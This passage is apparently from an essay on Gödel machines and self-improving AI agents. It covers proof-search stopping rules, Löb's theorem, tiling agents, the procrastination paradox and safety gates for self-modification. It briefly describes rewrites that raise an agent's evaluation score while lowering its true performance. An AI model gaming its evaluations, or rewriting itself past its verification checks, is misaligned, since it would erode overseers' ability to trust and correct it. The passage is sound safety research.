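The proofs for the 123 libraries are much narrower than a Gödel machine needs, because they don't rule out useless answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and apply to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

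*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the behaviour of an entire running program, down to its machine code. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof applies only to the model and the specification that someone has written. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty.

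A Gödel machine's specification is its target theorem, which is about expected utility. Proofs about code can establish most of what this theorem requires if the rewrite only makes the agent faster, as in Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine. If the outputs stay the same, finishing early does no harm and installing the new code takes little time, the rewrite is an improvement whatever the world is like. Many such rewrites could become practical if these proofs took less computation.

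Proofs about the code may not be enough when a rewrite changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot always takes a 30-minute route. A rewrite would send it over a bridge instead, which takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. The robot may be able to prove that the new code never crashes and always follows the map correctly. But the rewrite shortens the average trip only if the bridge is closed less than 25 percent of the time, and the code contains no information about how often the bridge is closed.

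If the robot's axioms don't settle whether the probability is above or below 25 percent, it can't prove that either route is faster on average, however fast proof search becomes. The robot can use observations in a proof, such as having found the bridge closed on 10 of the last 100 days, but it still needs an axiom about how those days relate to tomorrow.

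## When does requiring a proof defeat its own purpose?

A proof requirement is self-defeating if the agent expects less utility with the requirement than it could have had without it. The agent may do worse than if it had kept its old program and never searched for a proof, or worse than if it had made the change immediately without one. An agent that knows when to stop searching can expect to do at least as well as one that never searches, because it can always stop before the first step. But even with perfect timing, waiting for a proof may not be better than making the change immediately.

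### A simple model

This model is an illustration with made-up numbers. An agent has T steps left to run and is considering one change to its program. With probability q the change is good and adds g to the agent's reward in every remaining step. Otherwise it is bad and subtracts l per step. Each step of proof search subtracts k from the reward because it takes processor time away from acting. If the change is good, each search step has a chance h of finding a proof, and the agent makes the change as soon as it finds one. If the change is bad, no proof exists. The old program's reward without searching counts as 0.

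A failed search is evidence that the change is bad. After t failed steps, the probability that it is good is

q(t) = q(1 − h)ᵗ / [q(1 − h)ᵗ + 1 − q]

The next step finds a proof with probability q(t)h, and the proof is worth g for each of the T − t remaining steps. The agent should therefore continue as long as

q(t) × h × g × (T − t) > k

This is the myopic rule, which considers only one more step of search. It is optimal here, although it gave the wrong answer for the proof that needed exactly 50 steps. Both q(t) and T − t fall as the search goes on, so once a step isn't worth taking, no later step is either. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves that the myopic rule is optimal for all problems of this kind that have a last step. The proof works backwards from the end. With one step left, the rule considers all the search that remains, so it is optimal. With two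 steps left, if the rule is to stop now, it would also be to stop after the next step, so the option of searching longer adds nothing. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

The chapter's proofreading example is similar. Suppose a text has about 100 misprints, each reading catches half of those that remain, and a reading is worth the effort only if it catches more than five. The first four readings catch about 50, 25, 12 and 6 misprints. A fifth would catch only about 3, so the proofreader should stop after four.

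### What the agent gains and loses

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, a good change adds 1 per step, and each search step subtracts 0.5. The change is good with probability 0.8, and each search step has a 0.001 chance of finding the proof of a good change. The first search step is worth 0.8 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it subtracts, so the agent should start searching. After 327 failed steps, the probability that the change is good has fallen to 0.74 and only 673 steps remain. Another search step would be worth slightly less than 0.5, so the agent should stop searching.

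An agent that follows this rule gains 188.8 units on average from its proofs and loses 144.3 to searching, for a net gain of 44.5. If it instead searches until it finds a proof or runs out of time, it gains 294.7 from its proofs but loses 352.9 to searching, which leaves it 58 units worse off than if it had never searched. A Gödel machine runs this risk because it keeps searching until it has proved that it should do something else.

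Even with the best stopping rule, the agent finds a proof only 22 percent of the time. It gives up on a good change 58 percent of the time, and in the remaining 20 percent the change was bad.

Making the change immediately is worth 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.2l), or 800 − 200l. If a bad change does as much harm per step as a good one does good (l = 1), that comes to 600, more than 13 times what the agent gains by waiting for a proof. Waiting for a proof is better only if l is greater than about 3.8. If l is above 4, making the change without a proof is worse than not making it.

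These comparisons use expected utility, but Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that depend on the worst case. An agent with such a function could lose up to 1,000l by making the change and up to 163.5 by running the 327-step search. It would lose nothing by keeping the old program without searching, so it would do that. The proof requirement then can't be worse than making the change immediately, but any time spent searching is wasted.

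### How lifetime and search cost affect the result

The table varies the number of steps left and the search cost, and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column gives the harm per step above which requiring a proof, with the best stopping rule, is better than making the change immediately.

| Steps left | Search cost per step | Longest worthwhile search | Gain with best stopping | Gain if the agent never gives up | Break-even harm (l) |
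|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0 steps | 0 | −122 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 327 steps | 44.5 | −58 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,118 steps | 450 | 363 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3,816 steps | 6,337 | 5,801 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 842 steps | 228 | 224 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 steps | 0 | −411 | 4.0 |

A proof requirement suits an agent with many steps left, because such an agent has longer to benefit from a proved change. With 10,000 steps left, the requirement is worthwhile even if a bad change's harm per step is slightly smaller than a good change's benefit. With only 500 steps left, the agent shouldn't search for a proof at all, so the requirement blocks the change.

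Reducing the resources used in searching helps less than one might expect. Even if searching used no resources other than time, the break-even harm with 1,000 steps left would still be 2.5, because the agent loses the benefits of a good change while it waits and may never find the proof.

The stopping rule also implies a minimum size for changes worth trying to prove. With 1,000 steps left and a search cost of 0.5, a change has to add more than 0.625 per step. An agent that has already made its biggest improvements may have none left that justify a search.

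In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for agents that test changes to their own prompts, code and tools. Under their rule, an agent accepts a change only if the gains on tasks it fails outweigh the largest loss allowed on tasks it already does well, plus measurement error. As the agent's score approaches a perfect 1, the possible gains become too small to meet this condition. For example, if the agent fails 10 percent of the time, the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on the tasks it does well, and measurement error adds 0.02, then no change can be accepted once the agent's score reaches 0.935. The agent can improve past this point if it measures each change's actual losses instead of assuming the largest allowed loss.

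### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the agent knows its chance of finding a proof. If the agent believes the chance is 0.001 per step but it is really 0.0001, the same 327-step plan loses about 140 on average instead of gaining the 44.5 the agent expected. The agent would have done better not to search at all, even though it applied the right rule to its estimate.

The model also assumes that a search makes no partial progress. If the agent gets closer to a proof as it searches, the myopic rule, which looks only a moment ahead, can stop too early. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a fishing example in which this rule is optimal if each remaining fish gets harder to catch over time or stays equally hard to catch, but not if the fish get easier to catch.

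An agent may have several ways to look for a proof. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers an object hidden in one of several boxes, each with its own search cost. If the reward is the same wherever the object is, the best strategy always either stops or searches a box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. This suggests trying a method with a 2 percent chance and a cost of 1 before one with a 3 percent chance and a cost of 2. But for an agent with a limited life, the reward shrinks with time, which that problem doesn't account for.

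Several agents might also be able to use the same proof, which would give each a reason to let the others search for it. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) studied a game in which an uncertain option, if good, pays off after a random time. They found that free-riding leads to too little experimentation whenever the players' choices depend only on their current beliefs.

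### When waiting is especially costly

In the model, delay gradually reduces the value of a good change, but sometimes delay removes the value entirely. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about when to keep one's options open, makes both points. If the agent in the main example could make the change only during the first 200 steps, it would have an 18 percent chance of proving a good change in time.

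How much an agent loses by searching for a proof depends on what happens in the world while it searches. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers point out in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* that in Hutter's standard model, the environment waits while the agent computes. In their alternative, the agent and the environment change at the same time, and the agent's last output (or a provisional one) stays in effect until it has a new one. A car driven by such an agent would keep turning while the agent worked out whether to straighten the wheel.

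Waiting is also dangerous if the agent's current behaviour is harmful. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated an insurance company that starts with a capital of 1 and receives premiums of 0.01 a month. It has a 10 percent chance of a claim each month, and the average claim is 0.2, so claims average 0.02 a month, twice the premiums. The company went bankrupt in month 273 when it kept its capital in cash, but survived all 302 months when it invested everything in German shares and faced the same claims.

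This was a single run with share prices from 1990 to 2015, so it doesn't show that shares are generally the safer choice. But a company that kept its cash until it could prove that shares were better would probably have gone bankrupt. In another example, an insurer whose premiums are twice its average claims has only a 4 percent chance of ever going bankrupt, so it can wait for a proof with little risk.

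Some good changes are too complex for the agent to prove anything useful about them. Suppose this is true of half the good changes in the main example. The first search step is then worth only 0.4 on average, which is less than its cost of 0.5. The agent shouldn't search, so the proof requirement blocks a change that is still 80 percent likely to be good.

Requiring a proof may hinder large changes most, because they are often harder to reason about. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* describes a gate that accepts a change to a neural network only if the change is small. The gate relies on a bound on how much the network's behaviour can vary when its parameters move by a given distance. The paper tested the gate with random changes to GPT-2, an early language model, and counted a change as safe if the model's prediction error stayed below a set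 threshold. All 50 changes within the gate's size limit were safe, but the gate would have rejected all 100 changes outside it, 92 of which were also safe. The paper estimated the bound from samples, so the test didn't involve a complete proof of safety.

### Small risks over many changes

The model covers a single change. The case for requiring proofs is stronger when an agent makes many, because small independent risks add up. If each change has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of at least one over 1,000 changes is 63 percent. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the agent would have to reduce the risk of each change to about 0.001 percent. Ruling out a higher risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

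As *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues, proofs avoid this accumulation if their axioms are true. If all 1,000 proofs depend on the same axioms, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that those axioms are wrong, the total risk from this source is still 0.1 percent.

An agent that relies on tests can limit its total risk of accepting a bad change by dividing a fixed risk allowance among its changes. Cai and colleagues proved that this works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the allowances. But if 1,000 changes share an allowance of 1 percent equally, each gets only 0.001 percent, and a test that strict may reject most good changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe this as a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources spent on checking.

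*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* calculates how severe the trade-off can be. Suppose a gate based on test scores evaluates a million changes and must be strict enough to accept only one on average if all of them were unsafe. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation, it would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes. A verifier that can confirm half of the safe changes would accept 500,000.

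The comparison depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If the scores differed by four standard deviations, the same formula would give about 226,000 accepted changes instead of 87. The figure for the verifier also leaves out the time spent searching for proofs. The paper's own verifier only has to measure the size of a change, which is very quick.

An agent that maximises expected reward may still do better by making unproved changes, even with a 63 percent chance of a fatal flaw. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, each change adds 0.01, and a fatal flaw reduces its earnings to 0 forever. After 1,000 unproved changes, the agent earns 11 per step if it has survived, so it earns about 4.04 on average, compared with 1 if it makes no changes. If proved changes carry no risk, an agent that requires proofs does as well once it has proved 305 of the 1,000 changes, ignoring the resources spent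 searching. If it can prove only 100, it earns 2 per step and would do better on average by taking the risk. The argument for requiring proofs is stronger if a fatal flaw does damage beyond the loss of the agent's own future rewards.

Proofs also don't help if they are about the wrong goal. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of changes that each raise the agent's score on a limited evaluation but lower its true performance. A proof that the score will rise would be correct for each change, even though the agent would get worse every time.

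### Waiting before an irreversible change

Waiting can be valuable if the agent can't undo a change and may learn more about it later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this argument about environmental decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a choice between developing a piece of land now and deciding later. Development is permanent, but the uncertainty about its benefits disappears before the second period. The value of being able to decide later is

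E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits without and with development. This is the value of perfect information about the second period, calculated in the same way as the value of phoning the supermarket. It is never negative, because extra information can't make the best choice worse on average.

The same reasoning applies to an agent considering a permanent change to its program. Suppose there are two periods, and the change adds 100 per period with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 300 per period. Making the change now is worth 20 per period on average, or 40 in total. If the agent instead waits and learns after the first period whether the change is good, it can avoid making a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, so the agent should wait even though changing now has a positive expected value. Committing now to make the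 change in the second period would be worth only 20, so the value of being able to decide later is 80 − 20 = 60.

This value doesn't always justify waiting. If a bad change subtracted only 150 per period, making the change now would be worth 100 in total and waiting would still be worth 80. Waiting also has no advantage if the agent learns nothing in the meantime. As the OECD notes, the argument requires an opportunity to gather new information as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. In the original example, an agent that waits without learning anything gets 20 instead of 40.

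If the agent can undo the change after one period, it should make the change now. It gains 20 on average in the first period, then keeps the change only if it is good, which adds 80. The total of 100 is better than the 80 from waiting. Reversibility has a similar effect in the 1,000-step model. If the agent could recognise and undo a bad change after 50 steps, the break-even harm would rise from 3.8 to about 76 per step.

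A proof search may also provide much less information than it does in the land example. In the 1,000-step model, the 327-step search has a 28 percent chance of proving that a good change is good. If it fails, the agent's confidence in the change falls from 80 to 74 percent. If the search in the two-period example is equally unreliable and the agent can't make the change without a proof, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.28 × 100 = 22.4, compared with 40 for making the change now. Even if the search uses no resources, waiting is better only if the search has more than a 50 percent chance of proving a good change during the first period.

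## Can an agent prove that a faster reasoner is safe to become?

An agent that spends too long searching for proofs could try to rewrite its prover to search faster. This rewrite is harder to justify than most because the faster prover will find proofs the agent hasn't seen and use them to approve further rewrites. The agent therefore has to show in advance that those proofs will be right. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out the most natural way of doing this. An agent that avoids the problem by trusting its later proofs can instead put off a necessary act forever.

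### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T, and let □P mean "T proves P". An agent that trusts its own proofs would like to prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it already proves P.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system then proves that T doesn't prove P. In doing so it proves its own consistency, because the new axiom could cause a contradiction only if T proved P. But only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the enlarged system is inconsistent, and T therefore proves P.

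*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate Löb's theorem. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true. Similarly, unless a self-improving agent can prove outright that replacing the route planner raises expected utility, it can't prove that a future proof of that claim would be right.

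### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this to a simplified Gödel machine, A. A spends the first half of its time checking pairs (A′, P), where A′ describes an agent and P is a candidate proof that A′ does better than A. If P is valid, A becomes A′. If A finds no such pair, it spends the second half of its time running its original problem solver.

Suppose a candidate A′ is the same as A but checks proofs more efficiently. Say A has time to check a million pairs and A′ has time to check ten million. Among the extra nine million, A′ may find a pair (A″, P) and become A″. Christiano calls such a pair safe if P is not a valid proof or A″ is better than A′.

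A can show that any particular pair is safe by checking P, since a valid P gives A its own proof that A″ is better. But A doesn't have time to check nine million more pairs, which is why it wanted a faster checker, so it needs a general argument. The obvious one is that A′ acts only on valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions, but the second part is the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

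Christiano argued that if the extra proofs are varied enough, A can show that they are all safe only if it can prove directly that A″ is better than A′. In that case A doesn't need the extra search, because it can commit to becoming A″ after trying everything else.

The argument is informal. A only has to prove that A′ makes no destructive change if it makes no other change first, and Christiano found this condition very hard to reason about. He concluded that a Gödel machine might still improve itself, but would need a justification other than the obvious one.

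In the comments, a reader asked whether any rewrite could gain more than a factor of two. A's performance already includes whatever it gains by turning into A′, so A′ can beat A only by the time A spends searching, which is at most half. Christiano agreed that A and A′ must be about equally good, but thought the useful comparison was with an agent that never improves its prover. A could double its prover's speed in the first quarter of its time, double it again in the next eighth, again in the next sixteenth, and so on. After ten doublings, it would have used just under half of its time, and its prover would be 1,024 times as fast. In one more percent of its time, it could then do more searching than in ten lifetimes at the original speed.

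The potential gain is therefore large, but A has no obvious way to justify the doublings. Christiano thought that without them, A would be only about twice as fast as a similar agent that never changed its prover.

### Faster code that does the same thing

The same reader raised a simpler case. Suppose A's code contains a pointless delay, and removing it would make the same program run twice as fast. It seems A should be able to justify removing the delay.

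Christiano's answer depends on how A uses the time it saves. If A can prove that its problem solver always does better with more time, it can remove the delay and give the extra time to the solver. If A uses the time to examine more proofs, it must again show that acting on them is safe. This complicates Schmidhuber's example of a proof searcher with a faster subroutine. Each calculation gives the same output as before, but the searcher can reach proofs that it would otherwise have found too late or not at all.

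In *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, Wei Dai proposes avoiding this difficulty by having the agent prove only that the old and new provers prove the same theorems, not that those theorems are true. A commenter objects that this would let the agent copy its prover but not the rule by which it acts on proofs. If the theorems are misleading, a faster prover does harm sooner, so the agent would still have to assume that its own system is consistent to conclude that the faster prover is better.

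### Weaker successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can in turn do the same. This is hard because the agent usually can't predict what a better reasoner will do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers relied on an abstract belief that it was trying to win and searching effectively. Likewise, a tiling agent has to prove things about every action its successor might take, without knowing which one it will choose.

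Fallenstein and Soares study a simple agent of this kind in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. It has a default action and an untrusted "suggester", which may propose another action together with a proof that it is at least as good. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails. We can see that this agent does at least as well as its default if the theorems of its formal system are true. The agent would like to use the same reasoning to approve a successor with the same design.

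If the agent and its successor both use the same system T, the agent needs an axiom that whatever T proves is true before it can approve the successor. By Löb's theorem, T can then prove any statement to which the axiom applies. The agent would therefore conclude, among other things, that the successor's default action is no better than any other. Without the axiom, the agent can't approve the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

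They also described a partial solution, in which each successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is at T₀ and can't justify another in this way.

Starting at T₁,₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, but each one would still weaken the agent's reasoning, which can undo some of the benefit of a faster prover. Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that some statements have much shorter proofs in a stronger system, so a successor with a faster prover but weaker axioms could take longer to prove them than its predecessor did.

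### Does a limit on proof length help?

A real prover can write proofs only up to some length, so Löb's theorem might seem not to apply to it. Christiano suspected that a version for bounded proofs existed, which encouraged Critch to look for one.

Let □ₙP mean that T has a proof of P with at most n symbols. Critch's theorem is about a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows fast enough. For an efficient proof system, anything that grows faster than log k is probably enough. Suppose T proves

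for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some number. So if an agent could prove in general that its bounded proofs of p(k) are correct, it could prove p(k) itself, at least for large k.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version in which the proof of p(k) fits within k symbols once k is large enough. Critch's version relied on several assumptions about the proof system's efficiency, but the 2026 paper shows that its own system has the required properties.

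Critch illustrates the theorem with two programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k symbols that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. For large k, both programs find a proof and cooperate, though it may seem that each would wait for the other until both ran out of time. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

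The proof works because the programs cooperate if they can prove that they will, but proving that a rewrite is good doesn't make it good. If an agent assumed that its proofs about rewrites were always right, the same reasoning would let it prove that bad rewrites were good.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It presses by default and leaves the button alone only if it has proved that waiting is at least as good. An agent that fully trusts its later proofs can reason as follows:

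1. If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or not.
2. If I press it then, I will have achieved my goal.
3. If I don't, I will have proved that waiting is fine because I will press it later.
4. Whatever I prove is true, so in that case I will press it later.
5. Either way, the button gets pressed, so waiting is at least as good as pressing it now.

The agent therefore waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. The error is in the fourth statement, which is the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a consistent system.

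In the formal version by Fallenstein and Soares, pressing the button is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent gets from its next decision. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent here, but also prevents it from approving an obviously good successor.

Using a different formal system at each step doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the paradox connects it to a theorem about an infinite sequence of systems T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Suppose agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. Tₙ can prove that either agent n + 1 will press it or Tₙ₊₁ has proved that an even later agent will. Since Tₙ also proves that everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, it proves that some later agent will press the button,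 so agent n waits.

The same is true for every n, so nobody presses the button and every system has proved something false. The systems may still be consistent, but then they describe a number line with extra numbers beyond the ordinary 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the button gets pressed only at one of those extra times.

### Ways to stop procrastinating

A deadline blocks the paradox. If the agent must press the button by step 1,000, it can't put off pressing it at that step, so it presses it then, as it had earlier proved it would. But the agent has to know the deadline, and nothing in its goal discourages it from waiting until the last moment, so it could fail if the button breaks at step 900.

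Discounting gives the agent a reason not to wait. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing the button by 1 percent, pressing it at the next step is worth 0.99 instead of 1, so waiting is no longer as good as pressing now. But the agent also cares less about everything else in the distant future. A reward 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.00004 of the same reward today, so the agent could accept serious harm later for a small gain now.

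Discounting also makes a stronger form of trust possible. Fallenstein and Soares use an infinite sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next only about statements of the form "at every time, this checkable condition holds", such as "for every t, the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, so the systems can all be sound. With discounting, rewards after a sufficiently late date hardly matter, so the agent can write its comparison of expected utilities in the required form. It can then justify an unlimited number of rewrites, if its utilities and discount factors are rational numbers it can compute.

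Another solution is to put the successors in a well-founded order, meaning one that can't go down forever. For example, each agent could have a counter that must fall by at least one at every handover, as it does in the sequence from T₇ to T₀. An agent whose counter has reached zero has to act. This limits the number of handovers, so an agent that uses them on small speed-ups may have none left for a large one.

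Some researchers find it hard to take a paradox about infinite time seriously, since no real agent will run forever. A common reply is that people see immediately, even in the infinite case, that they have to press the button at some point, so a formal system that misses this lacks something that human reasoning has.

Schmidhuber's original target theorem also avoids this form of the paradox, because it requires switching to be strictly better than carrying on. Waiting can't be strictly better than pressing a button that already gives the maximum reward. But Fallenstein and Soares found another problem with the strict version. A Gödel machine can't prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine might happen to approve the best possible policy if it carries on. It therefore can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better. This problem affects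 the general argument but not the earlier lever example, where every step of delay loses a reward, whatever the machine might do later.

### Does the agent have to trust a new prover?

A commenter in *AI reflection problem* proposed a design in which the prover never modifies itself. A program O acts in the world, and a program M searches for proofs. When M proves that another program would do better than O, it replaces O with that program. If a fully self-modifying machine would need a century to find its first rewrite, M could use the same century to find an O that can modify itself.

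This works well for direct improvements to O, such as a faster route planner, because M doesn't need to trust any proof it hasn't found. But M stays slow. If the new O uses proofs in M's system to modify itself, M has to trust those proofs before it can approve O. Another commenter asked whether M would also have to consider that O might change M. The two programs may share hardware, and O could damage it by accident.

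A better division may be to keep only the checker and the axioms fixed. The agent can then replace the part that searches for proofs without proving that the replacement is reliable, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, this part is called the suggester. An agent could use a language model as its suggester and replace it whenever a better one became available, which would make the search faster without changing what counts as a proof. But the designers have to exempt the suggester from the proof requirement and trust the axioms.

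*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to a programming language's interpreter, with a proof in Lean. A small trusted checker accepts the change only if the proof shows that the change extends the language without altering existing behaviour. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication function, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

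Amin's condition is much easier to prove than a gain in expected utility, and it still holds after any number of accepted changes. The system can change the gate's rules only if the change passes another gate one level up. The method doesn't show that a change is useful, and it excludes changes that would improve existing behaviour.

Some critics of research on the Löbian obstacle have argued that every rewrite could come with its own proof of safety in this way. Supporters reply that a proof about the next program is enough if that program's behaviour is simple. But if the program will design successors, which will design others, the first agent can't examine them all in advance. It has to show that the whole process will keep working, which requires some form of trust in later proofs.

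### Calibrated belief instead of proof

Christiano later doubted that self-improvement needs special treatment. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that an agent with good judgement can estimate the value of a successor as it would any other uncertain quantity. People trust their own reasoning to the extent that they have seen it work, without an axiom that it is correct, and they change their minds when they learn more.

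He also thinks that an agent may need only tens of major changes, not billions. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system almost 14 times as efficient, and by then it can replace most of the earlier work. If each change had the 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw assumed earlier, the total risk over ten changes would be about 1 percent. This makes proof less important, but only if the agent's judgement is good to begin with.

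Logical induction is a theory of how an agent can form such judgements about mathematics. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means the agent gives the statement a 50 percent chance. The agent keeps adjusting its prices as it computes more. Roughly, the prices must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy with limited losses to make unlimited profits. An agent can therefore have a sensible probability for "this prover will approve a bad rewrite" without proving or disproving it.

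Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system, which Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, led to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a tiling result for agents that maximise expected utility and are "updateless", meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Under several assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know that it will use the same decision rule later, but not what it will do.

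The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent also has to know how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They hope to remove this weakness with a version of logical induction, but the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't had time to think.

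*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on their theorem and allows for errors. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by up to ε, the apparent advantage of modifying itself is at most ε, provided the other assumptions hold. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error goes to zero under further conditions. Even then, individual errors can be large, and one of them could lead to a permanent change.

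Neither result shows that an agent can safely adopt a faster reasoner. They give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change its decision rule, but an agent short of time does have a reason to want a faster prover. The follow-up leaves open the case in which the successor forms its own probabilities instead of sharing the original agent's, and a new prover would probably form its own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces proof that a successor is fully reliable with approximate trust over a limited period.

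### When more time can't help

An agent may fail to approve a faster prover because a safety proof takes too long to find or because none exists in the agent's formal system, T. More time helps only in the first case. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true, however long the agent searches.

Which case applies depends on exactly what the agent tries to prove. For any particular statement P and length n, T can prove □ₙP → P, in principle by checking every string of up to n symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then P follows, and if none is, □ₙP is false. An agent with a limited lifetime could therefore justify all the trust it needs in its successor's proofs of P, because the successor can only write proofs up to some length.

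But this may take far too long. If T can't prove P, proving □ₙP → P is at least as hard as showing that T plus "P is false" has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Friedman's bound applies to that system, so the proof must get longer as n grows. The agent would also need such a guarantee for every statement its successor might act on, or one proof that covers them all.

An agent can't use its own proof search to find out that a proof doesn't exist. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if the agent's proof system T could prove that it has no proof of some statement, it would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't do this. Because of Löb's theorem, the designers can tell the agent not to look for a general proof of self-trust, but they won't know whether a proof exists for most other statements, so the agent needs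 some other reason to stop searching.

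## Can the agent act before the search is finished?

An agent can often carry out the first steps of a plan while it keeps searching for the rest. This can let it meet a deadline it would miss if it finished searching first, but an early step can also rule out better options. Similarly, a self-improving agent can provisionally adopt an unproved rewrite if it can later undo the rewrite or has a safe program to fall back on.

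### Planning while options expire

Standard planning programs ignore the time that passes while they plan. Situated planning, introduced in 2018, takes this time into account, so options can expire during the search. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give the example of someone who can reach the airport by taxi or by train. Each plan needs five more minutes of planning, and both options expire in six minutes. If the planner divides its time equally, it finishes neither plan before the options expire, so it should work on only one.

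Situated planning still requires a complete plan before the first action. Elboher and colleagues dropped this requirement. In their model, the agent has several partial plans, each with its first actions already worked out. Each plan needs an uncertain amount of further computing time and has a deadline that may also be uncertain. At every moment the agent chooses which plan to work on and whether to start an action. Starting an action rules out every plan that begins differently. The agent tries to maximise its chance of completing some plan on time.

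Their main example is a traveller who has to reach terminal C within 30 minutes:

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time needed | 8 minutes | 4 or 8 minutes, equally likely |
| Known steps | Leaves in 6 minutes, takes 22 | 2-minute phone call, 20-minute ride |
| Unknown last step | Nothing (80 percent) or a 10-minute bus (20 percent) | Payment, which takes 1 or 10 minutes, equally likely |

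If the traveller needs a complete plan before leaving, they miss the train, which leaves two minutes before the plan is ready. The taxi takes 23 minutes if payment is quick and 32 if it is slow, so it works only if payment is quick and the traveller calls by minute 7. To call by then, the traveller must finish planning in four minutes rather than eight. Quick payment and four-minute planning each have a probability of one half, so the best chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

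If the traveller may leave with an incomplete plan, the best policy is to work on the taxi plan for four minutes. With probability 0.25, this produces a plan that will work, and the traveller calls the taxi. Otherwise the traveller takes the train and works out the rest on board, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. The total chance of success is

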